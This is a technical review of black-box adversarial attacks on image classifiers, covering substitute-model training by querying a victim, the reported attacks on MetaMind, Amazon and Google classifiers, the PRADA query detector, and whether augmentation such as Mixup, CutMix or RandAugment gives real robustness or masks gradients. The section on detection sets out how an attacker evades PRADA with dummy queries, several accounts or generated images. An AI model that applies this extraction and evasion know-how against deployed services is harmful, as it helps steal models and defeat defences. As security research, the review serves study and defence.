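The step size $\lambda$ was usually 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, so a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.4 or 0.6. In each round, the attacker

1. sends the new images to the victim and records its top label for each,
2. trains the substitute from scratch on all the images collected so far, and
3. makes one new image from each existing one.

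As written, the formula moves an image towards greater confidence in the victim's label, which is the opposite of FGSM. But *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure as FGSM, which moves images towards the decision boundary. A refinement by Papernot and colleagues reverses the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, so images move in both directions. For one network copying another on MNIST, this raised agreement, the share of test images to which the substitute and the victim give the same label, from 78.0% to 89.3% after nine rounds.

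Each round doubles the data, so $n$ starting images become $n2^\rho$ after $\rho$ rounds. The attacker sends each image to the victim once, so the number of queries equals the number of images. Ten examples of each digit make 100 starting images, which grow to 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten, all derived from the original 100.

To slow this growth, the attacker can augment only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round after the first $\sigma$ rounds. The total number of queries is then $n2^\sigma+\kappa(\rho-\sigma)$. With $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds take $800+2{,}800=3{,}600$ queries. In the MNIST test, combining this limit with the alternating sign gave 82.9% agreement, still higher than with the original method.

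### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to three commercial platforms, which trained classifiers automatically. They attacked these classifiers using FGSM with a budget of 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images when the substitute started from 150 MNIST test digits, and 78.72% when it started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The attack therefore didn't require images from the victim's dataset.

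The experiments on Amazon and Google started from 100 test digits and compared a neural network with logistic regression as the substitute. The table gives the victims' misclassification rates. The runs with 2,000 queries used the alternating sign and the limit on new images.

| Queries | Amazon, network (%) | Amazon, logistic regression (%) | Google, network (%) | Google, logistic regression (%) |
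|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

These results made the attack famous, but the tests were easy by current standards. The perturbation budget of 0.3 is about 76/255, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression, according to the company's documentation, which may explain why a logistic regression substitute could imitate it so well with only 800 queries. Both victims also misclassified about 8% of clean digits, and the attack's reported success rates count every misclassified image. Still, the results showed that an attacker with 100 images and a few hundred answers could build a useful substitute.

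### Agreement with the victim and transfer success

Agreement concerns ordinary images, while transfer depends on how the two models respond to small, deliberately chosen changes, so one can improve without the other. When Papernot and colleagues raised the step size from 0.1 to 0.3, the substitute's accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but transfer success at a budget of 0.25 fell from 22.4% to 10.8%. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, attacks from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy.

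Juuti and colleagues separated the two measures in a controlled comparison of query designs. The attacker had ten real images per class and received only the victim's top label for each query. Each attack used about 102,000 queries on MNIST or 110,000 on GTSRB. One design used FGSM steps away from the current class, and another used several smaller steps towards a randomly chosen class. A third did not use the substitute and changed brightness or colour at random, shifting every pixel value in a colour channel by the same amount. The table gives agreement, measured as an F-score that weights every class equally, and the success of targeted attacks with a budget of 64/255.

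| New queries | MNIST agreement (%) | MNIST targeted success (%) | GTSRB agreement (%) | GTSRB targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.0 | 28.3 | 39.6 | 59.3 |
| Steps towards random classes | 96.7 | 32.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Random colour changes | 88.9 | 6.4 | 63.9 | 9.5 |

On traffic signs, the colour changes produced the best copy of the victim but by far the worst substitute for a targeted attack. Juuti and colleagues suggest that colour changes improved agreement because the attacker's few photographs differed in contrast from the victim's training images. Transfer probably suffered because shifting a whole colour channel reveals how the victim reacts to lighting, but little about the fine pixel patterns that an adversarial attack exploits. For untargeted attacks on traffic signs, the success rate was 100% with FGSM queries and still 98.4% with colour changes, because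 the budget was so large. On MNIST, the untargeted rate fell from 77.0% to 27.0%.

This matters for any attacker who wants to generate queries with ordinary augmentations, including those in RandAugment. The victim had labelled all the colour-changed images, so incorrect labels can't explain the poor transfer. The choice of image also matters.

Whether the victim returns probabilities or only top labels also affects transfer more than agreement. With 50 real images per class and no synthetic ones, training on probabilities instead of top labels raised targeted success on GTSRB from 25% to 35%. Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities improved agreement by at most 3 points across their tests with only real images.

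Training the substitute better can have a similar effect. On MNIST, the original method of Papernot and colleagues reached 95.1% agreement but only 10.6% targeted success after 102,400 queries. Juuti and colleagues tuned the learning rate and training time, and took larger steps towards random classes. Agreement rose only to 97.9%, but targeted success rose to 39.3%. They found that larger steps help transfer, which conflicts with the earlier result on step size. The two studies trained their substitutes and crafted their attacks differently, so the best step size probably depends on the rest of the method.

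### Queries made without real images

Later work removed even the small starting set. *DaST* (2020) introduced substitute training for adversarial attacks without real images, using a generator network to create the queries. In *Delving into Data* (2021), Wang, Yin and colleagues gave the generator extra training objectives to make its images more varied within and between classes. They also attacked the current substitute with PGD and sent the resulting images to the victim, since these should lie near a decision boundary. The substitute then learned to match the victim's answers to both the generated images and the PGD images.

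One experiment compared several sources of queries for attacking a VGG-16 victim trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The substitute was VGG-13, a similar network. Knockoff Nets queries the victim with ordinary photographs.

| Images sent to the victim | Success with probabilities (%) | Success with top labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's training images | 23.2 | 10.4 |
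| ImageNet photographs | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 30.2 | 13.6 |
| Knockoff Nets | 31.6 | 20.7 |
| *DaST* | 32.5 | 19.3 |
| Varied generated images and boundary images | 42.3 | 26.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the objectives for variety. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, where the victim returned probabilities, a basic generator gave a success rate of 8.3%. Adding the objectives for variety raised it to 31.3%, and adding the boundary images raised it to 35.5%. The paper gives neither agreement figures nor a total number of queries, so it's unclear whether the substitutes became better copies of the victim or how many more queries the higher success rate required.

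The low figure for the victim's own training images is surprising. The standard substitutes of Zhang, Hu and colleagues fooled another VGG16 victim 71% of the time at the same budget, so the baselines in the table may have suffered from poor training settings. Results also vary with the substitute's architecture, which is another reason for caution. In *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021), Knockoff Nets substitutes with different architectures fooled a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10 between 43% and 63% of the time. The paper's own method, which erases parts of images to learn more from a victim that returns only labels, improved on the other methods by 4.9 to 16.2 points. Erasing resembles Cutout, which slightly weakened substitutes trained on ordinary labelled data.

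Researchers also disagree about which generated images are best. *Delving into Data* made the classes more different from each other, but *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that making them more similar helped more. Images that resemble two classes may reveal more about the boundary between them. A successor, *STDatav2* (2025), reports considerable further gains across four datasets and eight kinds of model.

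Methods without real images can need a very large number of queries. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2022) puts the cost of an earlier attack on a model hosted by Microsoft Azure at two million queries and points out that commercial services often charge for each one. An attacker with a pool of real photographs can fix the budget in advance. In an algorithm from *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), the number of new queries per round is

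$$k=\frac{q-s}{r},$$

where $q$ is the total budget, $s$ is the number of starting images and $r$ is the number of rounds. Half the new queries are natural images. The other half are copies altered with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the substitute's decision boundary. With 5,000 queries, 1,000 starting images and ten rounds, the attacker sends 200 natural and 200 altered images per round, so the cost no longer doubles.

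Querying the victim sometimes brings only a small advantage over ordinary training. *Can't Steal?* (2022) compared a substitute trained to copy the victim with a ResNet-18 trained normally on photographed house numbers. PGD adversarial images made with the copy reduced the victim's accuracy to 20.3%, while those made with the ordinary network reduced it to 24.6%.

### Mixed images with queried or inherited labels

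Mixup and CutMix reduced transfer when substitutes learned from the usual mixed labels. They may also reduce it when substitutes learn from the victim's answers, depending on how the attacker labels the blended images. Suppose the victim has classified one photograph as a cat and another as a truck, and the attacker blends them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Without querying the victim again, the attacker would label the blend 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. The victim might instead give that blend 0.95 for cat, so training on the mixed label would teach the substitute to behave differently from the victim and would likely reduce transfer again.

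If the attacker sends the blend and receives probabilities, the victim acts like the teacher in the "dark knowledge" experiments of Yang, Xiao and Yu, where a teacher's probabilities made CutMix helpful instead of harmful. The case for improvement is stronger here because the teacher is the network that the attacker wants to fool. If the victim returns only its top label, such as "cat", the attacker correctly learns which side of the victim's boundary the blend is on, but not how close it is to the boundary. Several blends of the same two photographs could locate the boundary more precisely, but would require more queries. These are predictions, because the query experiments described here did not test Mixup or CutMix in this way.

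A victim trained with Mixup may be an exception. It has learned to output roughly 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck for a 70/30 blend of the two, so the inherited label could approximate its output well. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's augmentation policy could check this with a few queries.

Label-preserving augmentation, in which each altered copy inherits the original image's label, is less risky. The victim probably gives most photographs the same label as their mirror images, and extra examples that require no queries may reduce overfitting when the attacker can make only a few hundred. Strong rotations or colour changes make the inherited label more likely to be wrong. An attacker could therefore query the victim on images whose labels are uncertain and reuse the original labels for mildly altered copies.

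### Detecting unusual queries

A defender can look for patterns that augmentation leaves in a stream of queries. One Jacobian-based step changes every pixel by $\lambda$, unless the value reaches the edge of the permitted range. On MNIST with $\lambda=0.1$, the new image is up to $0.1\sqrt{784}=2.8$ from its original in Euclidean distance. Many queries lie at similar distances, while the distances between natural images vary more.

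Juuti and colleagues' PRADA detector uses this difference. For each image a customer sends, it finds the distance to the nearest stored image that the victim put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$, which is close to 1 when the values follow a normal distribution. If $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$, the detector raises an alarm.

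On MNIST, with a detection threshold of $\delta=0.96$, PRADA detected Jacobian-based augmentation after 120 queries and steps towards random classes after 130, with no false alarms on simulated normal queries. Both attacks began with 100 real digits, so the attacker had received answers to only 20 or 30 synthetic images by then. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 caught Jacobian-based augmentation after 430 queries and colour changes after 550, but missed large steps towards random classes. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught those too, after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms on sequences of photographs taken while approaching a sign, which are what a self-driving car would send.

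An attacker can hide the pattern by adding dummy queries that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that 1,600 Jacobian-based queries on MNIST would need 14,274 dummies, and that across attacks the dummies would number three to ten times the original queries. These are lower bounds because the calculation used suitable distances without producing images that have them. Several simple ways of making such images failed. Papernot and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker could instead divide the queries among several accounts, which would take fewer queries.

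Generated images can evade the detector without dummies. In *ES Attack* (2020), PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic MNIST queries. The paper also judged the detector too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes PRADA's success against Jacobian-based augmentation to the mix of real and synthetic images in a single account's queries. An attack that uses only generated images doesn't produce this mix. A service could instead reject images unlike its normal traffic, or slightly alter the probabilities it returns. Altering the probabilities offers almost no protection against an attacker who uses only the top label, as long as the service keeps that label correct for its customers.

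## White-box tests of victims trained with augmentation alone

White-box attacks are a demanding test of whether the augmentation that a developer chooses for accuracy also makes the victim hard to fool. Such a defence would need much less compute than adversarial training, but augmentation alone gives almost no protection against strong attacks at the usual budget of 8/255. Early tests that suggested Mixup and CutMix help a great deal relied on single-step attacks.

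### Early claims for Mixup and CutMix

In the original Mixup paper, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet with and without Mixup, using random crops and flips for both. They attacked each network through its own gradients, with perturbations of up to 4, presumably on the 0–255 scale. Mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 9.3% to 24.8%, which they describe as 2.7 times more robust.

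Under a ten-step version of FGSM, the error rates were 99.9% without Mixup and 99.6% with it. Mixup thus raised the share of images classified correctly from 0.1% to 0.4%, which by the same arithmetic would make the network four times as robust. The top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 93.4% without Mixup and higher with it, at 95.8%. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues acknowledged that neither network withstood the iterated attack.

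The *CutMix* paper tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet with FGSM at 8/255 and used no multi-step attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Cutout | 77.1 | 11.5 |
| Mixup | 77.4 | 24.4 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 31.0 |

The differences in clean accuracy are far too small to explain the gains under attack. It was unclear whether those gains would hold against multi-step attacks, and there was already reason to doubt it. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends the network's internal representations instead of its input images, had reported large gains under single-step FGSM but no significant improvement under multi-step PGD. It named gradient masking as a difficulty in judging such results.

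Single-step tests still remained common. Zhang, Deng and colleagues illustrated their theory of Mixup with FGSM attacks on 1,000 photographs of house numbers. *Region Mixup* (2024) limited its gradient-based tests to FGSM, arguing that PGD is so strong that any gains would have little practical relevance. But a real attacker can take more than one step, so PGD's strength is a reason to include it.

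### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking makes a network look robust because its gradients don't guide the attack to nearby adversarial images. For example, the loss may rise slightly on one side of an image and then level off, while on the other side it dips before climbing steeply past the decision boundary. An attack that takes small uphill steps will stop where the loss levels off, even though there is an adversarial image within the perturbation budget in the other direction.

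Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable to an attacker. They broke six completely and one partially. Some of the defences used operations without a proper derivative, some made random choices when classifying an image, and others ran computations so long that the gradients vanished or exploded. Augmentation in training adds none of these features to the finished network, so if it masks gradients, it does so by changing the shape of the loss surface.

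Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checked its own defence, which isn't based on augmentation alone, for all five. Its results show what to expect from a network without obvious masking.

| Warning sign | Result for this defence |
|---|---|
| One step works better than many | 76.8% accuracy after 1 step, 44.8% after 40 |
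| Images crafted on another model work better than white-box attacks | 70.1% accuracy against 44.8% |
| An unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success | 0% accuracy |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images that PGD missed | None in 100,000 samples |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attack | 44.8%, 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1% accuracy at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

PGD can reach every image that FGSM can reach, so a well-run PGD attack should succeed at least as often. The first sign, higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, therefore means that the PGD attack got stuck or has bad settings. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth sign, a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger ones, which suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide. Mixup's accuracy of 24.8% under one step and 0.4% under ten fits this sign.

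A network can pass the usual checks and still mask its gradients. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) found this in defences that generally passed the published tests but lost much of their accuracy under a new attack, which takes its direction partly from a second model that does not mask its gradients. Like Mixup and CutMix, these defences trained on softened labels.

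### Why softened labels can mislead an attack

Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that label smoothing improves robustness to several attacks, including some with many steps. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, showed that such results can be badly misleading. They trained WideResNet-34-10, a large network, on CIFAR-10 with extremely smooth labels that gave the correct class 0.19 and each of the other nine 0.09. The table compares this network's accuracy with that of an adversarially trained network at a budget of 8/255.

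| Attack | Label smoothing (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| FGSM | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| APGD-CE | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| ODI | 0.15 | 49.1 |

Under PGD alone, the network trained with smoothed labels beats the adversarially trained one by more than 20 points. That result is suspect because the smoothed network does better against PGD's 20 steps than against FGSM's single step. The last three attacks confirm the problem, since the smoothed network loses nearly all its accuracy under them while the adversarially trained network loses very little. MultiTargeted aims at a different wrong class on each restart, APGD-CE is one of the self-adjusting attacks in AutoAttack, and ODI begins from starting points chosen to produce varied outputs.

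Fu and colleagues traced the effect to the scores that the network learns to give. Let $M_i=z_y-z_i$ be the margin between the raw score of the correct class $y$ and that of a wrong class $i$. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the training loss is

$$L=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\neq y}M_i+\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-M_i}\Big).$$

Without smoothing, only the second term remains, and larger margins always reduce it. The first term penalises large margins, so training settles on a compromise. If all margins are equal, the best value is

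$$M=\ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}.$$

For ten classes and $\alpha=0.9$, this gives $\ln(0.19/0.09)\approx0.75$. The measured scores are consistent with this. They range from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 for a network without smoothing.

Small margins can't be the whole explanation. Dividing every score by 20 would shrink the margins without changing any classification, and it would barely affect PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The problem must be the gradient's direction. An attack that targeted only the strongest wrong class from a random start did no better, leaving 74.1% accuracy, which counts against the explanation that label smoothing makes the gradient point towards all the wrong classes at once. Fu and colleagues found that varying the starting point helped most, which suggests that the loss surface is misleading close to the original image and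 more useful a little farther away.

Naseer and colleagues deliberately produced the same illusion. They trained a ResNet-18 on single-step adversarial images with large random starting shifts and varied only the label smoothing. This raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. The effect was much weaker when they trained with ten-step attacks.

### The 2025 comparison of augmentation policies

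In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten augmentation methods, including RandAugment and AutoAugment, and then added softened labels. The table shows results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Mixup and CutMix have no entry in the last column because they already use mixed labels in the main comparison.

| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | FGSM with softened labels (%) |
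|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1 | 4.6 | 0.43 | 16.7 |
| RandAugment | 92.6 | 6.4 | 3.72 | 43.5 |
| AutoAugment | 92.1 | 6.1 | 2.42 | 41.5 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 3.8 | 4.75 | 44.2 |
| CutMix | 90.6 | 23.4 | 4.89 | – |
| Mixup | 90.9 | 21.4 | 6.22 | – |

With RandAugment, about 372 of the 10,000 test images (3.72%) are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 43 for the baseline. That is more than eight times as many, but still very little protection. It's unclear whether the baseline used flips and crops. Its clean accuracy is about four percentage points lower than Fu and colleagues achieved with the same architecture, so it may have used neither.

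Adding softened labels to RandAugment raised the score under FGSM from 6.4% to 43.5%, which looks far more impressive, but the same network scored 22.1% under PGD. Wang, Li and colleagues interpret the improvement as real robustness from smoother decision boundaries. The experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that masking would produce the same pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, which could distinguish masking from real robustness. They used FGSM with and without a random start, ten-step PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (another gradient-based method) and an attack that alters single pixels.

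Softened labels seem to account for Mixup's gain under FGSM. When Wang, Li and colleagues mixed the images but removed the softened labels, accuracy fell to 3.9%, slightly below the baseline. CutMix kept 14.5% accuracy after the same change. Softened labels added 12 points to the baseline but 37 to RandAugment, so label softening and RandAugment reinforce each other, but it's not known whether they strengthen real robustness or masking.

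The PGD figures should be read with caution. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with RandAugment had 11.3% accuracy under PGD and 4.2% under FGSM, the reverse of what a sound test should give. Masking caused by RandAugment is an unlikely explanation, because all 11 networks in that comparison were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, including the baseline (6.0% and 2.8%). An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 was also more accurate under PGD (68.0%) than under FGSM (49.0%). Wang, Li and colleagues attribute its high PGD accuracy to training on the same attack, but the network of Mądry and colleagues was also trained on PGD and was less accurate under PGD than under FGSM.

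The attack settings are a more likely cause. PGD would give this pattern if its steps were too small to use the whole budget, or if its budget was smaller than FGSM's. The paper sets a budget of 0.03 (roughly 8/255) for generating its own training perturbations, but does not state one for the test attacks. Results from other studies also suggest that its PGD was weak. A ResNet-18 without the new method kept 20.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while comparable networks in other work score close to zero at 8/255. RandAugment also gave almost no protection against the $L_\infty$ attack in Yoo and Yoon's tests.

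The same doubts apply to the paper's proposed method, which adds perturbations from a separately trained generator to the training images. Combined with other augmentations and softened labels, it reached 48.8% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. That would rival adversarial training if accuracy stayed that high under AutoAttack.

### Newer methods with and without classical augmentation

In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier studies had tested new augmentations on top of classical ones such as flips and crops, so any gain could have come from the classical ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix, Cutout or, on CIFAR-10 only, synthetic images from a diffusion model. They used each method alone and combined with random crops, flips, rotations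 and colour jitter. They raised the probability of augmenting an image from 0.1 to 1 in ten steps and trained three networks per setting.

Their main measure, risk under attack, is the share of test images that a network misclassifies after 100 steps of PGD. The table shows how robustness changed relative to a network trained with no augmentation, not even flips. The last two columns give a separate measure for CIFAR-10, explained below.

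| Augmentation | Robustness, alone | Robustness, with classical | Near non-robust images, alone (%) | Near non-robust images, with classical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Much better | – | 13.4 | – |
| Mixup | Much worse | Better | 52.8 | 9.3 |
| CutMix | Much worse | Better | 53.7 | 15.7 |
| Manifold Mixup | Much worse | Better | – | – |
| Cutout | Slightly worse | Much better | 28.2 | 4.9 |
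| Synthetic images | About the same | Better | 38.8 | 12.3 |

The newer methods improved robustness only in combination with classical augmentation. Even then, little of the improvement can be credited to them, because no combination in this summary did better than classical augmentation alone. Applying Mixup or CutMix to more of the training images made the networks easier to fool, while changing the probability of Cutout had little effect. Gradient masking can't explain why Mixup and CutMix did so badly alone, because it would have made the networks seem more robust.

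*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), an earlier study from the same research group, tested ResNet-50 and also found the highest risk with Mixup. In that study, synthetic images from an older kind of generator gave the lowest risk, so the effect of synthetic data seems to depend on the experimental setup.

Classical augmentation has a real but tiny benefit in practice. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose budgets just large enough to reveal differences, 1/255 under the $L_\infty$ norm and 0.1 under the $L_2$ norm. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, risk under attack ranged from roughly 60% to 95%. Even the best networks misclassified close to 90% of the images at 2/255, about 98% at 4/255, and more than 99.7% at 8/255. Adding flips and rotations means the attacker must use a slightly larger change, but one still too small for a person to see.

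Two further measures were meant to explain the differences. *Decision-function roughness* is the share of random changes of a fixed length $r$ that alter the network's answer:

$$\hat r=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i+u_{ij})\big],\qquad \|u_{ij}\|=r .$$

Here $s$ is the number of test images, and $u_{ij}$ is one of $n$ random changes to image $x_i$. Across training methods, networks with rougher decision functions were also easier to fool, but this correlation doesn't establish that roughness causes the vulnerability.

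The other measure, *spuriousness*, gives the percentages in the table. It uses two existing sets of images, one built to contain the features a robust network relies on and the other those an ordinary, non-robust network relies on. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found each augmented image's nearest neighbour among both sets and the other augmented images. More than half of the Mixup and CutMix images were closest to a non-robust image, which fits their poor results. But CutMix images were also closest to a robust image most often (30.1%, against 8.8% for classical augmentation). The measure may therefore partly reflect how far the augmented images lie from one another.

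### Natural corruptions and adversarial changes

Papers on augmentation often report better "robustness" and mean robustness to noise, blur, fog and other natural corruptions. That is a different property. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, measure it as average accuracy over a set of corruptions $c$, whereas adversarial robustness requires the right answer for every change within the budget:

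$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\Pr(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\big).$$

In the main CIFAR-10 test by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, random changes altered at most about 1% of the networks' answers, while PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.1 caused errors on roughly half to nine tenths of the images. Such a gap would arise if, for every image, one small change in a million fooled the network, because a random change would almost never cause an error but an attacker who could find the exception would succeed every time.

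Augmentation can greatly improve average accuracy on corrupted images. Siedel and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-4 and tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Their baseline, which included flips, crops and label smoothing, had an accuracy of 71.6%. TrivialAugment raised this to 87.1% and AugMix to 86.6%, while Mixup and CutMix together reached only 74.6%. TrivialAugment and AugMix probably helped more because they train the network on many changes of colour, contrast and geometry, some of which resemble the test corruptions.

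Augmentation can make a network more robust to common corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 44.0% to 67.1%, the best result of any method, but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 4.6% to 3.8%. The ranking of methods also differs between the two kinds of robustness. In ImageNet tests, *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020) found that Mixup helped with common corruptions, whereas CutMix did better under FGSM.

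## Transfer experiments in which the victim, or both models, were augmented

A victim that is vulnerable to white-box attacks could still be hard to attack through a substitute, because the attacker has to use the substitute's gradients instead of the victim's. The original Mixup paper suggested that augmentation offers such protection. In a later experiment that augmented both models, augmentation gave almost no such protection, and attacks were usually weaker when the substitute was trained with the victim's augmentation.

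### A Mixup victim and a standard substitute

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two without Mixup and one with it. They used one of the standard networks as the substitute, and the other standard network and the Mixup network as victims. The attacks were FGSM and its ten-step version, with perturbations of up to 4. The table shows the victims' error rates.

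| Victim | FGSM (%) | Ten-step FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| Mixup | 46.0 | 40.9 |

On clean images, ResNet-101 had an error rate of about 22% without Mixup and 21% with it. The ten-step attack therefore added about 35 percentage points to the standard victim's error rate and 20 to the Mixup victim's. Mixup made a real difference against this transferred attack, although the Mixup network failed almost completely under the white-box version. The Mixup victim also made fewer errors under the ten-step attack than under the one-step attack, probably because the extra steps fitted the image more closely to the substitute.

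The comparison also favours Mixup because the standard victim had the same architecture and training recipe as the substitute, which makes transfer unusually easy. An attacker on a real service rarely has such a close match, so part of Mixup's advantage may disappear when the two architectures differ.

### AugMix and stylised images

*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) tested victims trained with AugMix and with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph is repainted in the style of a painting. The repainting removes most of the original texture, so the network has to rely more on shape. One Stylized-ImageNet victim was trained on both ordinary and repainted images, and the other on repainted images alone.

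All three victims and the standard substitute were ResNet-50 networks. The attacks trained a generator, a network that turns any photograph into an adversarial image for a chosen class. The table gives targeted success rates at a budget of 16/255. The first column of results is an average over four standard victims with other architectures.

| Attack | Standard victims (%) | AugMix (%) | Ordinary and stylised (%) | Stylised only (%) |
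|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 64.2 | 51.6 | 76.9 | 13.0 |
| CDA | 69.4 | 59.8 | 75.9 | 9.2 |
| TTP | 79.7 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 30.2 |
| M3D | 93.6 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 65.4 |

AugMix gave some protection against the weaker attacks, but its advantage over the standard victims shrank from 13 points with GAP to 4 with M3D, the paper's own method. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because the comparison does not include a separately trained standard ResNet-50, which would probably be easier to fool than the other architectures.

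Training on stylised images alone protected the victim much more, which fits the idea that networks trained on very different images share fewer weaknesses. But such a network is considerably less accurate on ordinary photographs, and adding those photographs back to the training set removed the protection. Very mild adversarial training protected the victim far more. M3D succeeded only 7.8% of the time against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5, presumably on the 0–255 scale.

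### Augmenting both models

Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained VGG16 victims on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, Cutout or adversarial training. They transferred attacks to each victim from a standard ResNet-18 substitute, a substitute trained the same way as the victim, and substitutes trained with various forms of regularisation. This comparison shows whether an attacker who knows the victim's augmentation should copy it.

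The published results for this experiment don't include the perturbation budget, but it was almost certainly 8/255. In the same paper's main experiment, the standard substitute fooled a standard VGG16 victim 42.3% of the time at 4/255, 71.4% at 8/255 and 90.6% at 16/255. Its success rates against the four augmented victims were between 69% and 80%, which fits 8/255, as do the targeted rates and those of the best substitute. The first row of the table comes from the main experiment at that budget, and the other rows come from the crossed experiment.

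| Victim's training | Standard substitute (%) | Matching substitute (%) | SAM with Jacobian regularisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | – | 96.6 |
| Mixup | 69.3 | 54.4 | 94.5 |
| CutMix | 79.5 | 54.6 | 97.6 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 46.7 | 96.9 |
| Cutout | 76.3 | 79.1 | 97.0 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51.3 | 77.0 | 89.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22.5 | 69.6 | 47.1 |

None of the four augmentations clearly protected the victim. The Mixup victim did 2 points better than the standard one, within the standard figure's error bar of 3.5 points, and the CutMix victim did 8 points worse. This conflicts with the original Mixup test. The difference in architecture between substitute and victim may explain the conflict, but the dataset, the budget and the attack also differed between the two tests, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

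Training the substitute with the victim's augmentation lowered the untargeted success rate by 15 percentage points for Mixup, 25 for CutMix and 26 for label smoothing. For Cutout it raised the rate by 3 points, too little to count as a gain without error bars. Targeted success against the Cutout victim was lower with the matching substitute (32.9%) than with the standard one (38.8%). For the other three augmentations, matching cut targeted success by more than half. Against the CutMix victim, for example, it fell from 42.4% to 14.2%.

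Adversarial training reversed the pattern, and the matching substitute did much better than the standard one. The victims' training was mild. The budgets are Euclidean lengths, and 0.05 is near the low end of the paper's range of 0.01 to 1. An attack at 8/255 can make a change about 35 times as long as that. Even so, the training reduced the standard substitute's success from about 71% to 22%.

### Why more similar gradients did not help

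The results for Mixup are puzzling because the matching substitute's gradients are much more similar to the victim's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured the average cosine between the two models' gradients for most of the same pairs of training methods.

| Victim's training | Standard substitute | Matching substitute | SAM with Jacobian regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | – | 0.219 |
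| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 0.073 |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.207 |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.131 | 0.178 | 0.224 |

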